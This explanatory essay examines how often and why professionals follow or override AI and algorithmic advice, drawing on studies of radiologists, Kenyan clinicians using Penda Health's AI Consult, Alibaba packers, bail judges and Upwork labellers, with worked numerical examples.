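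A tool can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 3 of 100 scans show bleeding, and an AI flags all 3 along with 5 healthy ones. The AI is right on 95 scans, but 5 of its 8 alerts are false. A radiologist who judges it by its alerts will think it is poor. When it flags a scan that looks healthy to her, she will usually be right to reject the finding. The survey recorded attitudes, not decisions, so it does not show that radiologists rejected 97% of conflicting results.

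### Who was right when they disagreed

Some recent studies compare both the AI and the radiologists with a reference diagnosis. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) tested doctors at different career stages in Singapore. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), radiologists could choose to consult an AI about possible fractures. The AI was right on 1,075 of 1,143 cases and the radiologists on 1,067. They disagreed on 144, so the AI must have been right on 76 of these and the radiologists on 68. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones fragile, and counts the cases where at least five radiologists contradicted the AI.

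| Images and readers | Disagreements | AI right | Readers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 67% | 33% |
| Mammograms, senior residents | 380 | 63% | 37% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 55% | 45% |
| Possible fractures after an injury, radiologists | 144 | 53% | 47% |
| Children with fragile bones, five or more radiologists | 86 | 12% | 88% |

A trainee in the Singapore study would have done better by following the AI whenever they disagreed. Doing so would have made much less difference for the consultants and the radiologists reading injuries. The last row is a special case because a view shared by five or more radiologists is more reliable than one person's. It also shows that an AI can be unreliable for an unusual group of patients.

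Doctors in other specialties sometimes accept AI advice far more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases from images switched to the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted its advice and 32% of those where they rejected it. Professors accepted it less often (66%) than trainees did. The clinicians were working with test images, so their mistakes did not harm patients.

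Even with real patients, it can be hard to say whether a rejection was a mistake. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the person reporting had disagreed. Staff said they could dismiss most of the AI's false alarms quickly. Some patients were diagnosed with cancer after someone had dismissed a positive AI finding, but the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the review found a definite error by the person reporting.

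## Why Kenyan clinicians only partly followed sound AI alerts

Experts who reviewed disagreements in the chest X-ray trial rarely found a definite error by the staff. Reviewers in Kenya were more critical of clinicians who used AI Consult, a tool that checks a patient's notes during a visit and suggests changes. They rated about 92% of the tool's most serious alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 19.5%.

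Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Clinical officers treat people of all ages, often with no specialist to consult.

The radiologists' tools usually answered one question, such as whether a scan showed a blood clot. AI Consult can comment on the medical history, tests, diagnosis and treatment in a single visit, so a clinician can follow one suggestion and ignore another.

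### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback and received a written response from an OpenAI large language model. Penda's staff checked 100 responses, gave 85 a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and judged none unsafe.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. Usage logs show a lower figure for most of 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, averaging 21.7%. Use may have kept rising after the study ended in October.

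Clinicians who asked the AI for advice often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors compared clinicians' notes from before and after the AI's response in 1,469 visits. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%.

Often no change was needed, since the doctors had no safety concern about the original notes in 63% of visits. But in 362 visits, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. In 118 visits, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk.

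The AI also gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%). The follow-up found that no patients came to harm as a result. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, only 22% of which they had adopted.

That comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left her plan alone would count as adopting harmful advice, but she had to change her plan to count as following good advice. The 58% therefore includes some clinicians who just kept their plans, while the 22% is closer to the share who changed theirs.

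### When to interrupt a clinician

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background of every visit. Whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes and moved on, the software sent everything she had written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to the model included Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. It returned a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

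- Green meant no concerns, and appeared as a tick.
- Yellow meant a moderate concern, and appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a serious concern, and appeared as a pop-up that she had to acknowledge before continuing.

She could acknowledge a red alert and still leave her decision unchanged.

Penda first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already told the patient what would happen next, and it was awkward to take that back. When the check ran too early, the model flagged missing information that the clinician was about to enter. Penda decided to run the check when the clinician left a section of the notes.

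The tool's speed mattered for the same reason. When many clinicians began using it at once, responses slowed, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

The designers also had to decide how serious a problem should be before it triggered a red alert. If this threshold is too low, clinicians get so many unimportant warnings that they start to ignore all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose a clinician makes 10 serious mistakes in a week. A high threshold produces 12 red alerts and catches 8 of the mistakes, and if she acts on 75% of the alerts, she corrects 6 mistakes. A low threshold produces 40 red alerts and catches all 10, but if she then acts on only 30% of the alerts, she corrects 3.

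Penda set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, were missing. It was more lenient about incomplete medical histories. The model's suggestions to add detail were reasonable, but following all of them would have meant writing far longer notes than clinicians were used to. After the launch, clinicians complained, and Penda stopped the tool from recommending things its clinics did not routinely do, such as taking children's blood pressure.

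### Fewer errors after Penda promoted the tool

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the model checked the notes and recorded its alerts without showing them, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report results from 39,849 visits, although the visits for the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

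A panel of 108 doctors checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions are clearer, but they are relative. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, or one fewer error for every 14 visits. The doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had help from the AI.

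Penda began promoting the tool in March, after noticing that clinicians were leaving many good alerts unresolved. Managers and respected colleagues explained why the tool mattered, described its strengths and limitations, and coached individuals. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches also persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

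Penda monitored the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one section of the notes was still red when last checked. It told each clinician her rate and how she ranked among her colleagues, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking, which suggests they had misjudged their own behaviour.

At the start, clinicians in both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

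Clinicians became more responsive to alerts and also triggered fewer of them. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians learned from earlier alerts. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first but worsened again towards the end.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the promotion. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable, and clinicians had time to get used to it. Everyone with the tool was subject to the promotion, so there was no comparison group that had the tool without it. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap. OpenAI funded the study and its staff helped to analyse the results.

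Clinicians were probably right to leave some alerts in red. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment section ended in red, compared with 34% where it ended in green. The colour was therefore informative about treatment, but the doctors saw no clinically meaningful error in nearly a third of the red visits. For the choice of tests, errors were about as common after red (29%) as after green (31%).

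### Two deaths and the alerts that might have helped

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about other patients. In three of the seven, the AI had raised an alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it.

One of these patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels, who died. The AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues later write that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases, and call for greater trust in the AI. But this death happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so the clinician may never have seen them. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged red alerts.

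In three of the five reports about other patients, the AI had recorded a red alert that might have prevented the problem, but the clinician could not see it. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, also died.

In the other four reports about clinicians with the tool, its alerts could not have helped, either because the AI missed the problem or because the notes lacked the necessary information. Penda's reviewers found no case in which following the AI's advice caused harm. Twelve reports are too few to compare the safety of the two groups.

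### A trial that measured patients' health

Better notes do not necessarily make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed the officers' patients for 14 days.

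The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included a patient coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or turning out to have a condition the officer had missed. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

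It may seem odd that the adjusted result favours the tool when the raw percentages do not. This can happen when one group has more patients at clinics where failures are common. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
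| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The trial's groups were also spread unevenly across clinics, with the Zimmerman clinic supplying 23% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 9% of the others. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but the trial still did not establish a benefit.

### What reviewers meant by an unjustified decision

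Six experienced Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so. They were neutral about 40 and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. For each alert, they recorded how far the officer had followed the advice and whether that decision was clinically justified.

The reviewers judged 71.6% of the decisions unjustified. The flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues shows that most of these decisions were partial compliance, so the figure does not mean that officers wrongly rejected seven in ten alerts.

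| How far the officer followed the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not at all | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Officers ignored the advice without good reason in 214 cases, or 21.4%. In another 487, they did some of what the AI recommended, but the reviewers thought they should have done more. In the remaining 15 of the 716 cases, officers followed the advice fully but should not have.

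Following a red alert normally meant changing something in the notes, so these figures are closer to a switch rate than to raw compliance. Officers also seem to have been poor at telling better advice from worse, since they followed none of the advice in 26% of the alerts with the top safety rating, 18% of those with the second-highest and 32% of the rest.

The verdicts are also limited because the reviewing doctors relied on records and may not have known when a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it. A verdict of "partly" could cover both an officer who left out a minor suggestion and one who left out the most important step.

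### Whether fuller compliance would have helped patients

Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on patients. They added no incentives to use it during the trial, unlike Penda in the second phase of the earlier study.

A rough calculation shows how partial compliance could hide a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 patients. Suppose the tool could achieve this if officers fully followed every red alert, and that an alert followed in part brings half the benefit of one followed fully. The officers in the trial would then have obtained this share of the possible benefit:

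19.5% + (57.3% / 2) = 48%

Failures would fall by about 5 per 1,000 instead of 10. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, so a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

The trial's best estimate is also 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The match is a coincidence, since the assumptions in the calculation are invented. Still, partial compliance could plausibly explain why the trial found no clear benefit, if following the advice would have helped patients.

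The tool may have improved officers' notes more than their decisions. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and their odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But the specific decisions that the researchers examined showed little sign of change. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for officers without it. They tested 5.1% of the patients they identified as at risk of diabetes, compared with 5.8% for officers without it.

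The researchers offer several other explanations:

- Patients' health depends on much more than what happens in the clinic.
- Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.
- Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and may have shared what they learned from the AI.
- Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear.

Treatment failure was also rare. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

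A good way to test whether following the alerts helps patients would be to give every officer the tool and randomly choose half of them for the coaching and rankings that Penda used in 2025. If the coached officers followed more advice and their patients did better, compliance would be a likely reason for the improvement. Simply comparing patients whose officers followed the alerts with patients whose officers did not would be less reliable, because officers may take alerts more seriously when a patient is very ill.

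### Reasons that researchers observed and reasons they inferred

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in early 2025 and found that slow software delayed the AI's feedback. They also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes too late to act on it. These problems help explain why clinicians left so many alerts unresolved in the first month. They are a weaker explanation for alerts left unresolved during the trial, which began after Penda had improved the software and coached clinicians to write their notes sooner.

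Obong'o and colleagues found other reasons when they studied the 2024 version through interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. Some clinicians skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Others complained that it recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya or tests that their clinics rarely did. Four said that it misidentified medicines, such as a local cough syrup that it identified as an antibiotic. Unreliable internet connections were another common complaint. These interviews mostly explain why clinicians did not ask for advice, rather than why they rejected alerts that had already appeared.

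In a survey about the 2025 version, clinicians mentioned alert fatigue and some alerts they thought were wrong. One clinician had prescribed injections to patients who could not keep tablets down, and still received red alerts after recording the vomiting in the notes. It would be reasonable to ignore an alert like that.

The evidence that low trust was a major cause is weaker. Seven interviewees recalled early scepticism or a fear that the AI would replace them, and said this faded with training and support. In their review of the 2024 version, Agweyu and colleagues argue that a few badly adapted recommendations led clinicians to ignore many good ones, but they did not measure each clinician's trust and compare it with what she did.

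Clinicians left much of the tool's advice undone even though they generally liked it. In 2024 they rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were favourable. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered the 2025 survey said it improved their care, although 21 others did not answer and may have liked it less.

It is plausible but unproven that clinicians did not understand the alerts. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) states that clinicians at first often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. Korom and colleagues note more cautiously that a clinician might leave an alert unresolved because she did not see it, did not read it or decided not to follow it, and that their measure cannot distinguish these reasons. Misunderstanding could explain why results improved after coaching, but social pressure could explain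 it equally well, because the coaching came with rankings and attention from managers.

Workload probably mattered, since acting on alerts takes time. In the 2025 quality study, a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest when the AI checked the notes most often. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so officers with the tool had little extra time for its advice. But neither study reports whether clinicians left more alerts unresolved when they were busy.

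The cost of tests could partly explain why clinicians followed some alerts only in part. If an alert recommends a blood test and a different medicine, a clinician whose patient cannot afford the test might change only the medicine. In the quality study, patients paid cash in about 44% of visits and had insurance in the rest. Penda could check whether clinicians skip recommended tests more often when patients pay cash.

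Patients' expectations may also discourage clinicians from following advice to prescribe less, because a clinician who withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may lose the patient. In the quality study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

Advice can also be correct without seeming worth the trouble. Njeri says a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to find a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But she finds the AI's advice helpful only about half the time, though it is rarely wrong. The trial's reviewers rated whether each alert was safe and appropriate, but those ratings don't show how much difference it would have made to the patient.

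Penda could learn more by asking clinicians for a reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved. The question would have to be quick to answer, or clinicians would click past it.

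## When warehouse packers and judges are right to override

The Kenyan clinician who prescribed injections to patients who could not keep tablets down had a good reason to ignore the AI's objections. Low compliance is a problem only if people would have done better by following the advice. Some people know things the AI does not, and their own decisions are better as a result. But this extra information can mislead people who cannot tell which parts of it matter.

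### Choosing a box at Alibaba

In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. The goal is to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and for two different reasons.

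Packers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than the algorithm recommended, because it did not account for items that fold or compress. Suppose an order contains a boxed teapot 12 cm tall and a jumper 8 cm thick. The algorithm adds the heights and chooses a box 20 cm deep. A packer who presses the jumper down to 4 cm can use one that is 16 cm deep. Sun and colleagues call this kind of override an information deviation.

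Sun and colleagues found that packers more typically switched to a larger box than the algorithm recommended, which took extra time and material. The items may fit into the recommended box in only one arrangement, which a packer may be unable to find or unwilling to keep looking for. The researchers call switching for this reason a complexity deviation. It doesn't require distrust of the algorithm, since a packer can believe the items fit but not manage to pack them.

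Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, then changed the algorithm to recommend a larger box for those orders from the start. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, packers switched 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

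The shorter packing time matters more than the higher compliance, because a company can raise compliance just by recommending what its workers would have done anyway. The effect on the whole warehouse was smaller than 4.5%, since the new algorithm changed only the targeted packages.

Under the old algorithm, packers used the recommended box or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages, so the new algorithm gave many orders a larger box than they needed. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) says Alibaba might spend more on boxes, but that the savings from fewer delays should be larger. Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) reports an estimate that the savings could exceed $3 million a year.

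The redesign dealt only with switches to larger boxes. When a packer finds a smaller box that works, the override is already an improvement, and the obvious remedy is to give the algorithm data on which items compress.

### Car parts with little sales history

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

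The average combines opposite effects. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) interpret this as a sign that merchants have a greater advantage over the tool when it has little sales history to learn from.

For example, a brake part for a recent car model may have sold slowly because few of those cars have needed repairs yet. A merchant who knows how many of them are on local roads can foresee demand that does not appear in past sales. She has less to add about a part the company has sold for 15 years. It might therefore be best for the retailer to let merchants override the tool on new products and restrict overrides on old ones.

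### How often judges follow risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the case is over. Many courts give judges a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

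The review describes the first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without it. Following the score more often might have led to worse decisions, since one analysis of the trial found that its recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and were needlessly harsh on cash bail.

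*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is much less favourable to judges. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the defendants who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and releasing everyone else.

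Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Because the algorithm usually recommended release, the two kinds of override were about equally common. In 100 typical cases, judges would release about nine people the algorithm recommended detaining and detain about ten it recommended releasing.

The remaining 82% is raw compliance, but the recommendation did influence some of these decisions. The share of defendants whom judges released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detention on the risk scale.

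### Why an override is hard to grade

If a judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, she has made a mistake if he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, but nobody can check. Researchers can observe misconduct only among the people judges release, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem.

We can't tell how many judges did worse than the algorithm by guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues tried assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

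It is also risky to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. The judge may have detained a man because he had threatened a witness, which was not reflected in the score. If so, he was more dangerous than the people with the same score whom she released.

A second difficulty is that the judge may have had goals other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. At sentencing, judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender need not reflect a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Bail is easier to study because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests.

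Even judges who share that aim can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A strict judge might agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest and still detain more of them.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues separated strictness from accuracy by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate if it released the same share of defendants

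Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 17.5%. The fair comparison is with releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If that would have led to 12 cases of misconduct, or 15%, the judge did worse than the algorithm by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do no better or worse than the algorithm on this measure.

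The judge will have detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from other judges' cases. Judges worked in shifts, and which judge a defendant got within a shift was close to random, so each judge saw similar defendants on average. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their cases show how low-scoring defendants in general behave after release, including the sort that a stricter judge would have detained.

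Where no judge had released everyone in a group, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that if judges released everybody, 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion.

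They also estimate that 69% did worse than chance. Releasing defendants at random would give an expected misconduct rate of 14.7%, however many were released, so a judge with a higher rate would have done better by choosing at random. The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its margin of error runs from roughly 41% to 97%, whereas the lower limit for the 90% figure is about 78%.

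Neither figure is a share of overrides. A judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may have made many good overrides and even more bad ones, as the car-parts merchants seem to have done.

The researchers also checked whether the judges had been pursuing other aims, because a judge who cared mainly about preventing violence might look inaccurate on a measure that counts missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, because the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

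These checks cannot rule out every other motive. For example, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

Research that assumes less about judges' aims supports a weaker conclusion. Rambachan's analysis of a different set of bail cases, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, allowed for judges having preferences that researchers cannot observe. It found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This minimum does not contradict the 90%, but it shows how much the larger figure depends on knowing what judges are trying to achieve.

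### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify exactly which ones, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The second group therefore probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm as well as those who beat it.

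Judges in the better group did not override the algorithm less often than the other judges, and they had similar experience, politics and demographics. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. To test whether the judges' private information helped, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. Judges in the better group were more accurate than the model that imitated them, so whatever else they used must have helped. The other judges were less accurate than the model that imitated them, which suggests that their private information made their decisions worse.

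Most of this information was in a written report. Judges usually decided before the hearing, after reading a few pages that included the defendant's race, address and charges, along with any "aggravating factors" a court officer had noted, such as a threat to a witness. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors, which strongly predict it.

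They also released fewer people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points. Judges in the better group showed no such drop.

When the researchers surveyed the judges about how they set cash bail, the better group put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The other group put far more emphasis on demographic factors such as race. Survey answers may not match what people do, but these fit the pattern in the court records.

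Persuading every judge to trust the algorithm more would probably reduce misconduct on average, but it could discourage the most useful overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering. The city could also add some of those facts to the algorithm, since officers already record the aggravating factors. Neither remedy has been tested yet.

### Advice for people who follow it only sometimes

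Alibaba's new algorithm accounted for overrides in advance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose a general method for doing this, which searches for the advice that leads to the best results when people follow only some of it. Most systems are instead designed to recommend the best sequence of decisions, on the assumption that people will carry it out.

They describe a person's behaviour with an adherence level, written θ (theta), which is the probability that she follows any given recommendation. Otherwise she does what she usually does:

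actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

This matters when one decision affects the next. Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover on a familiar drug. On a new drug, 90 recover if the doctor raises the dose after a week, but only 40 if she does not. She usually prescribes the familiar drug, and she usually leaves the dose alone whichever drug she prescribes.

The best plan is to prescribe the new drug and then raise the dose, so an ordinary system would recommend both steps. If the doctor follows each recommendation 70% of the time, 100 patients fare as follows:

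- 30 get the familiar drug, and 24 of them recover
- 49 get the new drug and the higher dose, and about 44 recover
- 21 get the new drug without the higher dose, and about 8 recover

On average, a total of 76.5 patients recover, fewer than the 80 who would have recovered without any advice. This is because the doctor follows the system's advice to put patients on the new drug, but does not always follow it closely enough for the drug to work.

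| Share of recommendations followed | Patients who recover, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 40% | 72 |
| 70% | 76.5 |
| 80% | 80 |
| 90% | 84.5 |
| 100% | 90 |

Raising adherence from 0% to 40% makes the results worse, and the advice helps only if the doctor follows more than 80% of it. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own illustrative example, the best plan does worse than no advice unless people follow it more than 95% of the time.

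To find better advice, their method works backwards, like the dynamic programming in Zara's pricing tool, but allows for overrides at each step. At an adherence level of 70%, a patient on the new drug has a 70% chance of getting the higher dose, so the drug's expected success rate is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

That is lower than the familiar drug's 80%, so the system should recommend the familiar drug. If the doctor followed 90% of recommendations, the new drug's success rate would be 85%, and the system should recommend the new drug.

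None of this applies to a single decision with a fixed adherence level. If the new drug cured 90% of patients without any change of dose, recommending it would help whenever the doctor followed the advice and do no harm when she didn't. Low adherence would reduce the benefit but wouldn't change the best advice.

Choosing a box in the packing experiment can take more than one step, although it seems to be a single decision. A packer who tries the recommended box and then fetches a larger one has wasted time on the first attempt. Packers were also more likely to follow some recommendations than others, so changing the recommendation could change their adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their method to cases where adherence varies with the situation or the recommended action.

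The method was tested only in simulations. In one, staff decide when to repair a machine that wears out, and their usual practice is to wait. Advice that assumed staff would always follow it gave results up to 13% worse than advice designed for staff who follow only some of it. When staff followed at least 88% of recommendations, the two kinds of advice were the same.

In practice, a company would need to know how often people follow advice and what they do when they don't. The basic method also treats overrides as unrelated to whether the advice is right. That assumption underestimates people who override mainly when they have useful private information, such as a merchant with a new product or one of the better judges. Switching to safer advice for them could sacrifice gains they would have achieved.

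Changing the habit that makes the advice fail may also work better than changing the advice. If a hospital taught the doctor to raise the dose whenever a patient was on the new drug, 90% of those patients would recover, and the system could recommend the drug no matter how rarely she followed its advice.

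## Why workers reject advice they may trust and understand

An employee can believe an AI is right and still override it. She may worry that following it will make her look unable to do the job herself, or she may not manage to carry out the advice. Experiments with online workers provide evidence of both.

### Letting an evaluator see who used the AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people follow AI less when someone who can affect their career is watching. In July 2025 he hired 450 Americans with data-labelling experience through the freelancing website Upwork. The job took about 30 minutes and paid $10. Workers knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, and that the selection would depend partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

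Each worker saw 50 blurred images and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as "bear" or "bicycle". An AI then gave its answer. If they disagreed, the worker could keep her answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it did well on some images people find hard but occasionally missed easy ones.

The groups differed only in what the HR specialist would see, which Almog explained to the workers in advance. The specialist saw each worker's share of correct final answers and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker read that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same task again with the same AI. Workers who wanted to be invited back therefore had good reason to get as many images right as possible, whether or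 not the specialist could see their use of the AI.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
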